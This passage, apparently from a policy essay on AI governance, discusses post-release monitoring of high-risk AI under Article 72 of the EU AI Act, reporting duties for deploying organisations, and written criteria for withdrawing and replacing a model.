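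Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release, but Galdón-Clavell points out that much of the data this requires is produced by the organisation using the system. The approver should therefore require both the data holder and the submitter to report, as a condition of approval. There is little evidence on how well this works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found little direct research on how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

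Finally, the approval should state which result will lead to the model's withdrawal, who can withdraw it, and what will replace it. With a written limit, officials don't have to argue about how large a gap is acceptable after they have spent years on a project. The replacement also needs a fairness test, preferably before the original model goes live.
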